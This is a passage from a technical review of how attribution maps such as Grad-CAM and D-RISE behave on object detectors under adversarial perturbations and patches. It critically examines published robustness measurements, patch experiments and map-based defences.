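Whether a box counts as kept or altered depends on the IoU threshold $\gamma$. A box that moves to an IoU of 0.85 with the original is kept at $\gamma = 0.5$ but altered at $\gamma = 0.9$. Two studies with different thresholds could therefore report different robustness for identical maps.

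If an attack changes "pedestrian" to "pole", comparing the old map for "pedestrian" with the new map for "pole" mixes the effect of changing the image with the effect of explaining a different class. Explaining the "pedestrian" score in both images, and then the "pole" score in both, is more informative because it shows what support "pedestrian" lost and what support "pole" gained. Vadillo and colleagues warn that a plausible map can help to convince even an expert that a wrong class is right, so a sensible-looking map for "pole" is no evidence that the image is clean.

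A vanished detection is easiest to handle in a laboratory test, where the clean image is available. The detection in the clean image supplies the box and the class, so the tester can find the nearest candidate without a human label. A deployed camera provides only the attacked image, so someone has to notice the missing pedestrian first.

Even when applied to the right candidate, many methods are poorly suited to explaining why a detection disappeared. The important evidence is the evidence against the detection, because it lowered the score. Grad-CAM, DetGrad-CAM and ODAM set negative values to zero, so their usual maps show only the remaining support. D-RISE sums the masks that leave a region visible, so a region that suppresses the pedestrian appears darker than its surroundings. An engineer looking for the cause can examine those dark regions or keep the negative values in a gradient-based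 map.

The choice of target scalar also matters more on perturbed images. If an attack has pushed a sigmoid probability down to 0.001, a map computed from that probability would look blank on a scale shared with the clean image. Computing the map from the logit avoids this.

An invented detection is the simplest kind to explain because it has a box, a class and a score, which give every method something to start from. It is also the hardest to compare with the clean image, which has no map of the same detection, so $R$ is undefined. An engineer can still see which evidence the attack added by explaining the same candidate's score in the clean image, where it was too low to display. Explaining a false detection generally leads back to its cause, except when an attacker has designed an adversarial patch to stay out of a Grad-CAM map.

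### Measuring how different two maps are

The result of a robustness test also depends on $D$. Spearman's rank correlation compares how two maps rank all the pixels. Top-$k$ overlap is the share of the $k$ highest pixels that the maps have in common. The Pearson correlation compares the values themselves, so a few pixels with very high values can dominate it. Ghorbani and colleagues also measured how far the map's centre of mass moved.

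These measures can disagree about which of two changes is worse. In this example, the original map has six cells in a row, with most of its weight on the first two:

| Map | Values | Rank correlation | Top-2 overlap | Pearson correlation | Shift of the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50, 0.30, 0.10, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| Background reordered | 0.50, 0.30, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.10 | 0.43 | 100% | 0.96 | 0.26 cells |
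| Peak moved | 0.10, 0.05, 0.50, 0.30, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.54 | 0% | −0.19 | 1.30 cells |

The last map looks more changed to a viewer because its peak has moved. Rank correlation is nevertheless higher for this map, because it gives a swap between two unimportant cells the same weight as a swap between two important ones. Kendall's rank correlation, which *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) describes as the proportion of pairs that keep their order, has the same weakness. It is 60% for the reordered background and 73% for the moved peak.

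A pedestrian may fill 1% of a detector's input image, so the order of the other 99% of the pixels largely determines the rank correlation. Class-activation maps also complicate the ranking because they set many cells to exactly zero, which leaves those cells tied.

Top-$k$ overlap avoids the background but depends on $k$. If $k$ is 1,000 and a distant pedestrian covers 400 pixels, at least 600 of the top pixels lie elsewhere, even if the map covers the pedestrian perfectly. Setting $k$ to a fixed share of the box's area would make small and large objects more comparable. Top-$k$ overlap also doesn't measure how far a peak moves, so a shift of two pixels can score as badly as a shift across the image.

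SSIM, the patch-by-patch measure from the randomisation tests, has the opposite problem with small objects, because blank patches count as identical. If 90% of the patches are blank in both maps and the rest have nothing in common, the average SSIM is still 0.90. Computing it only around the object would help, but would miss any weight that an attack moved to the far side of the image.

Ghorbani and colleagues found that, of the measures they tried, the shift in the map's centre of mass agreed best with the changes people could see. For detectors, this shift should probably be divided by the size of the box, since 30 pixels is minor for a bus but moves the map off a distant pedestrian. The centre can also stay in place while a map splits in two and moves to both sides of an object, so this measure works best together with top-$k$ overlap.

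These numbers are hard to interpret without a baseline. One baseline is the effect of random noise of the same size as the attack. In several of the experiments on classifiers, such noise accounted for much of the change. Another is the disagreement between methods on unaltered images. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper, 2024) compared maps from different methods on 1,000 ImageNet images and found an average Pearson correlation of 0.48 for ResNet-50 and 0.22 for another classifier, ConvNeXt-tiny. An attack on ResNet-50 that lowered the correlation between the old and new maps to 0.5 would therefore change the map about as much as switching to a different attribution method.

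## Maps from detectors attacked across the whole image

Research on whole-image attacks against detectors has mostly examined detections and seldom attribution maps. The few published map comparisons use attacks that also change the detections, so it helps to know first how much these attacks usually change them.

### What four attacks did to seven detectors

In February 2026, Winter and colleagues took seven detectors trained on COCO and tested them on attacked PASCAL VOC images. Two of the attacks, CAA and EBAD, try to change class labels. OSFD distorts the detector's internal features without aiming at a particular kind of error. PhantomSponges adds one fixed perturbation to every image to make the detector report objects that aren't there. The table gives the percentage by which mAP fell, at an IoU threshold of 0.5:

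| Detector (backbone) | CAA | EBAD, built on YOLOv3 | OSFD, built on YOLOv3 | OSFD, built on Mask R-CNN | PhantomSponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (convolutional) | 92.1 | 74.5 | 91.3 | 67.3 | 16.0 |
| Faster R-CNN (convolutional) | 95.7 | 72.5 | 90.7 | 89.8 | 17.2 |
| FCOS (convolutional) | 41.2 | 39.0 | 92.6 | 88.7 | 18.8 |
| DETR (convolutional) | 54.7 | 53.9 | 89.5 | 89.8 | 18.4 |
| Mask R-CNN (transformer) | 15.8 | 17.1 | 85.5 | 99.4 | 10.9 |
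| YOLOX (convolutional) | 10.6 | 12.1 | 84.3 | 76.1 | 19.1 |
| DINO (transformer) | 3.8 | 4.5 | 27.3 | 40.2 | 2.3 |

For OSFD, the finding that attacks transfer poorly to transformers holds only for DINO, a successor of DETR. The other two detectors with transformer components, DETR and Mask R-CNN, lost more than 85% of their mAP. Against CAA and EBAD, the purely convolutional YOLOX held up better than either of them. YOLOX and DINO are also the most accurate detectors in the test, so accuracy or newer training methods could explain the pattern as well as architecture does. DINO's largest loss, 40.2%, came from an attack built on Mask R-CNN, which has the same type of backbone. (The text of the paper gives DINO's loss under OSFD as 27.3%, overlooking this column.)

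The kind of damage affects how many maps a tester can compare. EBAD reduced the share of labelled objects that YOLOv3 found with the right class by 51.0%, but reduced its average precision with all classes merged by only 19.5%. Most boxes therefore stayed near their objects with a different label. OSFD reduced the two scores by 70.2% and 93.5%. It left YOLOv3 with a correctly labelled box on about 26% of the objects, down from 86%, so a comparison limited to matched detections would lose most of its cases. PhantomSponges left 76%, which makes it a better choice for measuring map robustness, but none of the map studies below used it. (The published rows for FCOS and Mask R-CNN in this breakdown are identical. The error is probably in Mask R-CNN's row, since its merged-class score is lower than its ordinary mAP, which happens for no other detector.)

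The attacks also differ in how visible they are, and the maximum change per pixel is a poor guide to this. OSFD built on YOLOv3 had the smallest maximum change, 7 out of 255, but scored 0.19 on LPIPS, which measures how differently the inner layers of an image classifier respond to two images. EBAD with a limit of 10 scored 0.11. Winter and colleagues looked at the images and judged that changes scoring below 0.2 are hardly perceptible and that those above 0.3 leave visible artefacts. CAA, at the strength in the table, averaged 0.31.

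Two attacks that Winter and colleagues left out of the main benchmark lost much of their effect when the image size or the detector's implementation changed. AFOG lowered DETR's mAP to 13.2% at the image size the attack worked on, but resizing the attacked images to their original dimensions brought it back up to 66.6%. TOG lowered the mAP of one implementation of YOLOv3 from 78.7% to 1.9%, but lowered another's only from 75.8% to 59.5%. Attribution software that resizes its input, or loads a different copy of the detector, may therefore produce a map for an image on which the attack no longer works. The tester has to check that the error still occurs on the exact input used to make the map.

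### A kite, a train and a bear

*DetectorDetective* (Vellaichamy, Hull et al., 2022) presents an interactive tool that offers the most detailed comparison of maps. A user picks a COCO photograph, and the tool displays it beside a version attacked by projected gradient descent, which repeatedly follows the gradient of the detector's loss. For both images, it shows Grad-CAM and plain gradient maps from Faster R-CNN, feature maps at five scales from the fine-grained P2 to the coarse P6, and the outputs of the stage that proposes regions. The paper works through three photographs and reports no quantitative measurements.

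The detector found a kite in the first photograph. In the attacked version, it reported many objects in the empty sky. Grad-CAM highlighted the kite before the attack and the sky after it. The fine-grained objectness map also shifted from the kite to scattered patches of sky.

In the second, the detector still recognised a train but misplaced its box, and the Grad-CAM map moved up with the box. The P2 features looked much the same in both images, but the pattern in the coarse P6 map of box offsets changed from horizontal to tilted after the attack.

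In the third example, the detector relabelled a bear as a dog without moving the box. Vellaichamy and colleagues first write that the gradient maps emphasise the lower half of the face in both images, and that the attacked map gives less weight to the eyes. They later write that the attacked map gives less weight to the lower half of the face. Both accounts sound like reasonable explanations of why a bear would look like a dog, so it is easy to fit different explanations to the same pair of maps.

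Each map also covers everything detected in the image rather than a single matched detection. If the detector outputs a dozen boxes in the sky, the map will highlight the sky. The caption for the train figure describes the map in nearly the same terms, as "shifted above to accommodate box". In both cases, the map repeats what the new boxes already show.

The internal features add more because they suggest where in the network the error begins. For the train, the difference first became clear in the coarse box offsets. This could be tested directly by copying the clean P6 values into the network while it processes the attacked image. If the box returned to the train, the attack's changes to those values would be responsible for the shift.

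### A map that fades but does not move

Pham, Vuong and colleagues (2024) illustrate a different result in *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors*. Their attack raises the detector's loss by changing only pixels inside its predicted boxes, so it covers the whole image only when the boxes do. It stops once the image differs from the original by a set amount or enough detections have disappeared. On COCO, it cut the mAP of YOLOv8x, the largest model they tested, from 40.0% to 0.05%.

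A single figure, meant to explain the attack, shows Grad-CAM maps from before and after it, again without measurements. The map stayed on the same boxes, but its intensity changed as the confidence scores fell. The objects went undetected because their scores had dropped below the threshold.

Pham and colleagues write that the perturbation changes the model's attention "and, thereafter, its detection". Grad-CAM can't establish that order, because it works backwards from a score the detector has already computed. Their figure fits the opposite reading at least as well, in which the map became weaker because the score did.

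The two sets of pictures may disagree because the attacks differed. The attack in *DetectorDetective* could alter the sky and produced false objects there. Pham and colleagues left the background unchanged and mainly lowered scores, so their map was less likely to spread.

### Blur and salt noise instead of an attacker

Ordinary image degradation is a useful comparison because it also lowers scores but isn't optimised to fool the detector. NRTK, a toolkit for testing vision models on degraded images, includes a worked example that combines it with XAITK, a toolkit for attribution maps. The example runs YOLO11 on 27 aerial photographs from the VisDrone dataset, with five levels of blur and five of salt noise, which turns random pixels white. The lowest level of each leaves the image unchanged. The example makes D-RISE maps for up to ten detections per image at every level.

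Unlike the two attack studies, this workflow scores its maps numerically. It keeps the part of each map above 0.8 and compares it with the closest labelled box, using measures such as IoU and the share of the box that the map covers. But it never compares the degraded map with the clean one. Its scores measure localisation, so a map could move from one end of a bus to the other without changing them much. The workflow also correlates each score with the detector's confidence but does not print the correlations, which would help to show whether maps get worse as confidence falls.

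The pictures don't support everything in the commentary. The example follows one labelled object and skips any noise or blur level at which none of the explained detections corresponds to it. For salt noise, it skipped three of the four levels, leaving only the unaltered image. Yet the commentary describes the map moving to pedestrians under slight noise and returning to the original object under heavy noise, so it probably describes an earlier run. For blur, two levels remained, and the confidence changed little between them. That result is for one large object, however, and mAP over all the images fell sharply.

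The example uses 150 masks per map. OpenTeams' *XAITK Tutorial* warns that a reasonable map may need 1,000 or more, and Petsiuk and colleagues mostly used 5,000 for D-RISE. Some of the apparent movement between levels could be noise from using too few masks. Another NRTK notebook, *Exploring the Effects of Perturbations on Saliency Map Generation*, calls the link between saliency maps and natural robustness "currently unclear", and this example does not clarify it.

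### Using a map to decide what to attack

Other researchers do the reverse and use a map to guide an attack. If the map marks what a detection depends on, disturbing the marked evidence should damage the detection more than disturbing something else. This resembles a deletion test, but with small perturbations instead of blacked-out pixels.

Chen, He and colleagues (2020), in *Relevance Attack on Detectors*, suppress the attribution map itself. They compute it by a form of layer-wise relevance propagation on YOLOv3, then test the altered images on eight other detectors. Their argument is that different detectors rely on similar parts of an image, so an attack on one detector's map should disrupt them all. On 5,000 COCO images, with no pixel value changed by more than 16, the mAP of YOLOv3 fell from 33.4% to 0.7%. These are the results for two detectors that the attack had no access to:

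| Change to the image | mAP of Faster R-CNN | mAP of EfficientDet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 53.9% |
| Random noise | 31.6% | 48.6% |
| DAG, an attack on the predictions | 23.4% | 40.6% |
| Attack on the map | 20.5% | 39.9% |
| Attack on the map, plus a general technique for improving transfer | 17.0% | 35.0% |

Chen and colleagues report that the attack more than halved the mAP of all eight detectors, but EfficientDet's fell by only 35%. More than half of the attack's advantage over DAG came from an additional technique that doesn't involve attribution. Attacking the map alone gained 2.9 points on Faster R-CNN and 0.7 on EfficientDet.

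The result is therefore only weak evidence that the map is faithful. The map also depends on the prediction, because the propagation starts from $y(1-y)$ for each class probability $y$ that it explains. This value is 0.24 at a probability of 0.6 and 0.09 at 0.1, so suppressing the map can be an indirect way of suppressing the score. Chen and colleagues show that YOLOv3's map loses the outlines of the objects as the boxes vanish, but they designed their attack to change the map in this way. Their argument also relies on different detectors having similar maps, which they show only in pictures.

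Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler (2025) provide stronger evidence in *Out-of-the-box*. Their method, Black-box Causal Attacks, first looks for a minimal sufficient set, a small set of pixels that still produces the detection when everything else is masked. It then perturbs only pixels from that set. They tested YOLO11, RT-DETR and Faster R-CNN on COCO images in which the detector had found exactly one object.

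For YOLO, 62% of these sets extended at least partly outside the detection's box, which Navaratnarajah and colleagues call one of their most surprising results. But fewer than 1% of the sets were entirely outside the box, and for the most confident detections an average of 94% of the pixels were inside. Still, disturbing only the outside pixels was sometimes enough to make an object disappear. In those cases, a map restricted to the box would have missed pixels that mattered.

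They also tried D-RISE maps as the guide, extracting a sufficient set from each map. With the visible change limited to an LPIPS of 0.05, noise guided by these maps removed YOLO's detection in 32.7% of the images, compared with 10.0% for noise around the edge of the box and 0.3% for noise over the whole image. The comparison with the box edge shows that the maps contained more useful information than the position of the box alone.

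Restricting existing attacks to the sufficient set made them less effective. One attack removed 27.7% of the detections when it changed nearly every value in the image, and 24.0% when it was restricted to the set and changed a small fraction of the values. The marked pixels account for much of the detector's vulnerability but not all of it. Navaratnarajah and colleagues suggest that a detection may have several sufficient sets, so that disturbing one leaves another intact. If so, a map that shows one set is correct but incomplete.

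Noise can introduce a misleading pattern as well as destroy a useful one, so even a successful attack on marked pixels doesn't prove that they held the original evidence. Blurring the pixels or replacing them with a neutral colour is less likely to add a pattern. In a simpler preliminary test, Navaratnarajah and colleagues found that blur also removed some detections.

### Does a scattered map explain the failure?

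The scatter in a pair of maps like those of the kite could have contributed to the detector's failure or resulted from it. If it resulted from the failure, the map only reflects the lower score. People often assume that the scatter contributed when they conclude from such maps that the detector failed because it responded to the sky.

A detector can fail even when its map doesn't scatter. In the pictures from Pham and colleagues, the map stayed on the objects that the detector missed. Scatter also isn't enough to cause a failure. Ghorbani and colleagues moved a classifier's maps to a different part of the image without changing the predicted class, although no comparable result exists for a detector.

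A lower score can also make a map look scattered even when the background values haven't changed. Suppose a confident detection has map values of 8 on the object and 0.4 on parts of the background. After rescaling to a maximum of 1, these become 1 and 0.05, and the background looks blank. If an attack lowers the object's values to 0.8 and leaves the background at 0.4, the rescaled values are 1 and 0.5. The detector now seems to rely more on the background, although only the values on the object changed.

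Measurements by Navaratnarajah and colleagues on unattacked images point the same way. The less confident YOLO was, the more of the sufficient set lay outside the box:

| Confidence | Number of detections | Average share of the set inside the box |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20–0.29 | 194 | 53% |
| 0.38–0.47 | 236 | 73% |
| 0.56–0.64 | 293 | 79% |
| 0.73–0.82 | 664 | 89% |
| 0.91–1.00 | 1,322 | 94% |

Suppose an attack lowers a detection's score from 0.93 to 0.27, and the share of attribution inside the box falls from 94% to 53%. The map looks much more scattered, but no more so than the map of an ordinary detection with a score of 0.27, so an engineer would learn nothing from it beyond what the score already showed. A fall to 20% would be more informative, because the low score alone would not explain it.

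The table is only a rough standard. Detections with low scores may involve smaller or partly hidden objects, and their values vary widely, with a standard deviation of 38 percentage points in the lowest group. RT-DETR's averages range from 22% to 85%, so an attacked map also has to be compared with figures from the same detector. A closer control would be to blur the original photograph until the same object scored 0.27, then compare the resulting map with the attacked one. The NRTK workflow could supply such images if it matched them by score.

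OpenTeams recommends making maps for a few important images, such as those on which an attack has succeeded. This saves computing time, but maps of successful attacks alone can't show whether maps scatter just as much when an attack fails. If they do, scatter doesn't distinguish successful attacks from failed ones.

None of the before-and-after comparisons includes a control of this kind, so the published pictures don't show that scattered attention causes detectors to fail. When an attack lowers the score, the simpler explanation is that the map changes because the score does. The guided attacks are better evidence that maps can be used to find vulnerable pixels, but they mostly use maps of the clean image, made before the detector fails.

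A laboratory test could check whether a map shows where the attack caused a particular failure, because the tester has both versions of the image and can copy clean pixels back into the attacked one. Suppose an attack has lowered a kite's score from 0.90 to 0.20. If restoring the tenth of the image that the map highlights raises the score to 0.70, and restoring a random tenth raises it only to 0.25, the map shows where the attack does most of its damage. If both raise it to 0.25, the map is no better than a random selection. The two versions differ by only a few brightness levels per pixel, so the restored region has no conspicuous edge, and the test largely avoids the artefacts that blacking out pixels creates.

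## Adversarial patches and whether the map shows the cause

Like the dots that Petsiuk and colleagues planted, an adversarial patch puts a cause of the detector's output in a known place, so a tester can check whether an attribution map marks the patch. Unlike the dots, a patch doesn't require retraining the detector.

### What the patch test assumes

The test rests on a short argument:

1. The patch is the only difference between the clean image and the attacked one, so it caused the change in the output.
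2. A faithful map marks what caused the output.
3. A faithful map of the attacked image therefore marks the patch.

A patch can change a detection just by covering part of the image, so this needs to be ruled out before attributing the change to the patch's pattern. If a plain white square in the same place has no effect, the pattern must be the cause.

A faithful map may not mark the cause of a detector's error, because most maps show the evidence for an output, and a patch can change the output by adding evidence against it. Suppose a pedestrian's logit is 4, with 3 from the body and 1 from the pavement, which gives a probability of 0.98. A patch contributes −5, which lowers the logit to −1 and the probability to 0.27, so the detector no longer reports the pedestrian. A map that sets negative values to zero, as Grad-CAM and ODAM do, gives the body 3, the pavement 1 and the patch 0. This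 map correctly shows the remaining support for the pedestrian, but it fails a test of whether it highlights the patch. A signed map would give the patch −5, which accounts for the entire change in the logit.

What a faithful map should show therefore depends on what the patch did:

| Effect of the patch | Score to explain | Where the patch should appear |
|---|---|---|
| Invents a detection | The new detection | Among the positive evidence |
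| Changes the class | The new class | Among the positive evidence, unless the patch only weakened the old class |
| Makes a detection vanish | The missing detection | Among the negative evidence, which most maps leave out |

Kuroki and Yamasaki (2023), in *BSED*, make signed maps for detectors using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it. The attribution of region $i$ is the average change in the detection's score $f$ when that region becomes visible:

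$$a_i = \mathbb{E}_S\big[f(S\cup\{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

Here $S$ is a random set of other visible regions, with every set size equally likely. BSED estimates this from 6,000 masked images. Its scores were slightly better than D-RISE's on COCO with the small detector YOLOv5s (0.667 against 0.636 for insertion, 0.034 against 0.035 for deletion), but it took 174 seconds per map, compared with 47 for D-RISE.

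In one photograph, YOLOv5s missed a person. Kuroki and Yamasaki used the labelled person as the target and found negative values concentrated in the background. When they masked a few of the most negative pixels, the detector found the person. The image contained no patch, and a single example proves little, but explaining a vanished detection calls for a map that shows which pixels count against it. A map that shows only supporting pixels does not explain why the detector missed the object. Padmanabhan and colleagues obtained a map of supporting pixels for another missed person, in a boat. It covered the whole person and part of the boat, and they could only suggest that the person's features were not prominent enough.

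### A patch in the corner of the image

Saha and colleagues attacked YOLOv2 with a 100 by 100 pixel patch near the top left corner of a 416 by 416 image, covering just under 6% of the image. For each of the 20 PASCAL VOC classes, they used only images in which no object of that class touched the patch.

| Content of the square | mAP |
|---|---|
| No square | 76.04% |
| White | 76.33% |
| Random noise | 76.20% |
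| Out-of-context picture | 75.93% |
| Adversarial patch | 55.42% |

Covering the corner did no harm, so the damage came from the pattern. Saha and colleagues also excluded false detections on the patch from the score, because these could have lowered mAP without affecting any real object. The damage varied widely by class. Average precision fell from 83.3% to 48.0% for trains, but only from 76.3% to 71.3% for dining tables. Each image in this experiment had its own patch. One patch per class, tested on new images, was about as harmful, lowering mAP from 76.85% to 56.24%.

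A patch in the corner of an image can affect the detection of an object elsewhere because YOLOv2's later layers carry information between positions. Saha and colleagues replaced the filters in those layers with 1-by-1 filters, which cannot do this. The patches no longer lowered the detector's mAP, which was 59.55% without them and 59.57% with them. However, the modified detector was 17 points less accurate on clean images than the original, because context from other positions also helps it detect objects.

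A map confined to the detection's box, such as G-CAME's, would not have shown the cause in any of these images, and a map that did show it would have received a lower localisation score.

A map that extends beyond the box can still miss the patch. The patch weakened detections, so its contribution to them was negative, and DetGrad-CAM discards negative values. Saha and colleagues used DetGrad-CAM to compare how much context different detectors rely on, and the patches would have allowed a stricter test of the method. For an attack like this one, a map has to cover the whole image, keep its negative values and come from an early enough layer.

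*SwitchPatch* (2025) presents maps for an attack that hides a stop sign only when a triggering context is also in view. Without the trigger, the sign was the brightest part of the map. When the attack hid the sign, the brightness had moved to the trigger. When the trigger was present but the attack failed, both were fairly bright, and the sign was dimmer than it was without the trigger. *SwitchPatch* takes this as confirmation that the attack shifts the model's attention from the sign to the context. The failed attack suggests a gradual effect, but the maps show only the size of each contribution, not whether the trigger counted against the stop sign or in favour of something else.

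### Patches that hide people and still resemble "person"

Liang, Li and Huang (2021), in *We Can Always Catch You*, studied patches that people hold in front of themselves to hide from YOLO. They made Grad-CAM maps for the probability of the class "person" and found most of the hottest points on the patch, although they had expected the patch to count against that class. Patches that hide dogs likewise had high scores for "dog".

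YOLO's confidence is the product of objectness and class probability, and these patches lower the objectness, which explains the result. Suppose a person has an objectness of 0.9 and a class probability of 0.9, for a confidence of 0.81. With the patch, the objectness is 0.1 and the class probability 0.95, so the confidence falls to 0.095 and the detector misses the person. The class map still correctly marks the patch as evidence that any object here would be a person. A map of objectness would show the cause of the disappearance as a negative value on the patch.

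Liang and colleagues also compared, for each pixel, the direction of change that would raise the objectness with the direction that would raise the Grad-CAM score. The directions were opposite for 50.3% of patch pixels and 7.93% of normal pixels. They conclude that lowering the objectness raises the Grad-CAM score, but 50% is what chance would give if the two directions were unrelated. On normal pixels, the two scores mostly rise and fall together, while on the patch they show no such link. This explains how a patch can lower one score without lowering the other, but not why its "person" score ends up so high. Liang and colleagues suggest, only as a possibility, that the patch looks like phantom people standing in front of the real one.

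The attack by Saha and colleagues lowered the class probability without targeting objectness, so the class map is the one to examine for their main patches. A separate attack on objectness lowered mAP to 58.49%. A tester can choose which map to make by checking whether the class probability or the objectness fell.

A map of the final confidence covers both cases. For the hidden person above, it weights the objectness gradient 9.5 times as heavily as the class gradient.

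### Camouflaged cars and printed T-shirts

Two other studies of detectors use Grad-CAM to explain why a patch or camouflage works. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *CCA*, painted one car in a simulated city with a learned pattern and measured how well detectors found the other, unpainted cars. The table gives the average confidence for those cars at locations not used in learning the pattern:

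| Paint on the central car | YOLOv3 | Mask R-CNN | FCOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary colours | 57.10% | 48.87% | 34.02% |
| Random pattern | 54.06% | 48.79% | 33.77% |
| Learned camouflage | 53.25% | 47.97% | 33.60% |

The learned camouflage lowered confidence by less than one point compared with a random pattern. On YOLOv3, most of the fall came from having any pattern at all. Hu and colleagues also learned a camouflage meant to raise confidence, and report that it did better than ordinary colours. But on these YOLOv3 images it reached 54.97%, below the figure for ordinary paint.

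Hu and colleagues' Grad-CAM evidence is three pairs of pictures from YOLOv3. The unpainted cars were dimmer when the central car had the learned camouflage, and in one pair the brightness moved to the camouflaged car. The maps were not rescaled separately, so the dimming is real. But the average change was 0.8 points, so shifts as large as those in the pictures can't be common. The maps are also for the class "car", so the camouflaged car could be bright simply because it is a car.

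In *DOEPatch*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2023) tested patches that hide people from several detectors at once and also work on printed T-shirts. They made Grad-CAM maps of 288 test images with and without each patch, and calculated how much of the area inside the person's box differed between the two. For one patch, 60.92% of that area differed.

That number comes from maps that Tan and colleagues made with VGG16, so it does not describe any of the attacked detectors. VGG16 is a classifier trained on ImageNet, whose 1,000 standard classes do not include "person". The patch also lies inside the measured box, so any printed square would probably change the map there to some extent. Tan and colleagues tested how squares of noise and plain blue affected the detectors' accuracy, but they report no such control for the maps.

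Comparing their three patches casts more doubt on the measure:

| Detectors the patch was made for | Map area changed | AP, YOLOv2 | AP, YOLOv3 | AP, Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | n/a | 80.68% | 87.00% | 91.04% |
| YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 | 60.92% | 13.19% | 29.20% | 60.91% |
| All three | 64.96% | 27.90% | 45.35% | 46.23% |
| YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN | 68.27% | 59.64% | 45.09% | 47.10% |

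On YOLOv2, the most damaging patch changed the maps least, and the least damaging patch changed them most. Tan and colleagues write that the change in the maps shows a severe disturbance of the person's features, which led the detector to fail. Their own figures give little reason to think the change in the maps is connected to the detector's failure.

### Patches that Grad-CAM does not mark

The most direct use of the patch test comes from classifiers. Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018), in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, put a patch covering 8.2% of the image in a corner, where it made the network predict a class of the attacker's choice. They then made Grad-CAM maps for that class. With ordinary patches, most of the map usually fell on the patch, as the test requires. They also made patches that change the prediction while staying out of the map:

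| Classifier | Map on ordinary patch | Map on hidden patch | Success of ordinary patch | Success of hidden patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 76.26% | 6.80% | 99.98% | 77.88% |
| ResNet-34 | 61.9% | 8.2% | 100.0% | 90.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 71.3% | 5.3% | 99.9% | 93.6% |
| GAIN, trained to give better maps | 37.90% | 3.2% | 94.34% | 94.70% |

An evenly spread map would put 8.2% of its weight on the patch, so the hidden patches received no more weight than an average area of background. Because the attacker could change only the patch, Subramanya and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM is "not necessarily showing the true cause of the prediction". They do not draw this conclusion from attacks on the whole image, where the cause has no single location.

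One possible reply is that the patch won by weakening the other classes. If the logit for "bulldog" is 10 and the logit for "soccer ball" is 4, a patch that lowers the bulldog logit by 7 makes "soccer ball" the answer without adding evidence for it. A correct map for "soccer ball" would then leave the patch blank. This could explain some cases, but ImageNet has 1,000 classes and the attacker chose the target at random, so the patch would have had to push down every class that started above the target.

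Another reply is that Grad-CAM's averaging step is at fault. Averaging the gradient may matter for VGG19, but it loses nothing on some classifiers, including ResNet-34. Before Grad-CAM removes negative values, its map for ResNet-34 divides the class score exactly among the cells, apart from a constant.

If only 8.2% of the ResNet-34 map was on the patch, most of the positive evidence in the last layer was in other cells. The patch must have reached those cells through earlier layers. Grad-CAM correctly showed where the last layer's evidence was, but the map was misleading about the image because a cell's evidence need not come from the pixels at the same position. The patch test makes the further assumption that it does. The map is still wrong for someone who wants to know which pixels to cover.

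Grad-CAM can miss a patch even when nobody designed the patch to evade it, although other figures for ordinary patches partly support the view that it is good enough for ordinary debugging, where nobody is trying to deceive it. Subramanya and colleagues tested one ordinary patch for each of 20 target classes on the GAIN network. The patch for "bus" worked on 92.6% of images but received 0.0% of the map, and the patch for "potted plant" worked on 98.7% but received 1.1%.

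Occlusion, a method that changes the image, did better. It slides a small black square over the image and records how far the score falls at each position. On the GAIN network, 80.44% of its map fell on ordinary patches and 31.59% on the hidden ones. Subramanya and colleagues present this as evidence that their attack carries over to a second method, and the attack did weaken the map considerably. But the hidden patch's share of the map was still almost four times its share of the image area. The occluding square was only 11 pixels wide and the patch was 64, so most of the patch stayed visible at every step. Covering the entire patch at once would be a stronger check.

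These experiments did not include a detector. Detectors also combine information across the image in their earlier layers, so there is no obvious reason their maps should be more reliable. A Grad-CAM map without a bright spot is therefore poor evidence that an image contains no patch.

### Locating patches with maps

Several defences use a map to find a patch and remove it, but a map marks any influential region, and most influential regions are harmless. *Jujutsu* (Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2023) addresses this problem for classifiers by adding a second test, which relies on the fact that a patch usually keeps its effect when moved, while a natural feature such as a dog's ear usually doesn't. It takes the image region that scores highest on a SmoothGrad map, copies it into an unimportant part of another image, and raises the alarm only if the classifier gives both images the same label.

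The problem persists in newer systems. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) presents a defence for models that control robots. The defence scores how much the camera image disagrees with the robot's internal position readings, then traces that score back to the pixels. The resulting map marks both the patch and the robot, so the defence has to remove the robot's expected location from the map.

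Liang and colleagues used their odd finding about "person" scores to build a filter for YOLO. Before the detector runs, the filter paints the 15% of pixels with the highest Grad-CAM scores grey. It recovered 46 of 50 hidden people, lost none of the 50 in clean images, and took 85 milliseconds per image. In their example, the detector still missed the person when the filter removed less than 10% or more than 30% of the pixels.

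ADAV, the driving-video defence in Mu's *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (2024), handles vanished objects better because it can compute a map without a surviving detection. It compares YOLOv5s's raw outputs for the current frame with those from half a second earlier. If they differ too much, it uses the size of the difference as the target scalar and computes a map by guided backpropagation. Pixels that suppress objects increase this difference, so a patch that hides objects can show up as positive evidence. ADAV then masks small regions whose total attribution is unusually high for that image and runs the detector again.

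Mu tested it on 100 driving videos and on copies of them with a moving patch added:

| Defence | mAP with patch | mAP without patch | Frames per second with patch | Frames per second without patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 46% | 63 | 63 |
| Local gradient smoothing | 30% | 38% | 35 | 35 |
| JPEG compression | 23% | 41% | 8 | 8 |
| Universal defence frame | 20% | 43% | 62 | 63 |
| ADAV | 36% | 44% | 20 | 56 |

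ADAV recovered a little over half of the accuracy lost to the patch. This suggests that the map often located the patch, but the evidence is indirect because Mu does not report how closely the masked regions matched the patch.

For large patches, the alarm caught 95% of attacked frames (recall 0.95), and 17% of its alarms were false (precision 0.83). With the reported accuracy of 0.88, these figures imply that it flagged roughly 19% of clean frames, or about six per second of video. Mu considers these false alarms acceptable because the map of a clean frame may contain no unusual region to mask, and the small loss of mAP on clean video supports that. The alarm would be much less useful for warning a person. For small patches, recall fell to 0.52, although these patches also do less damage.

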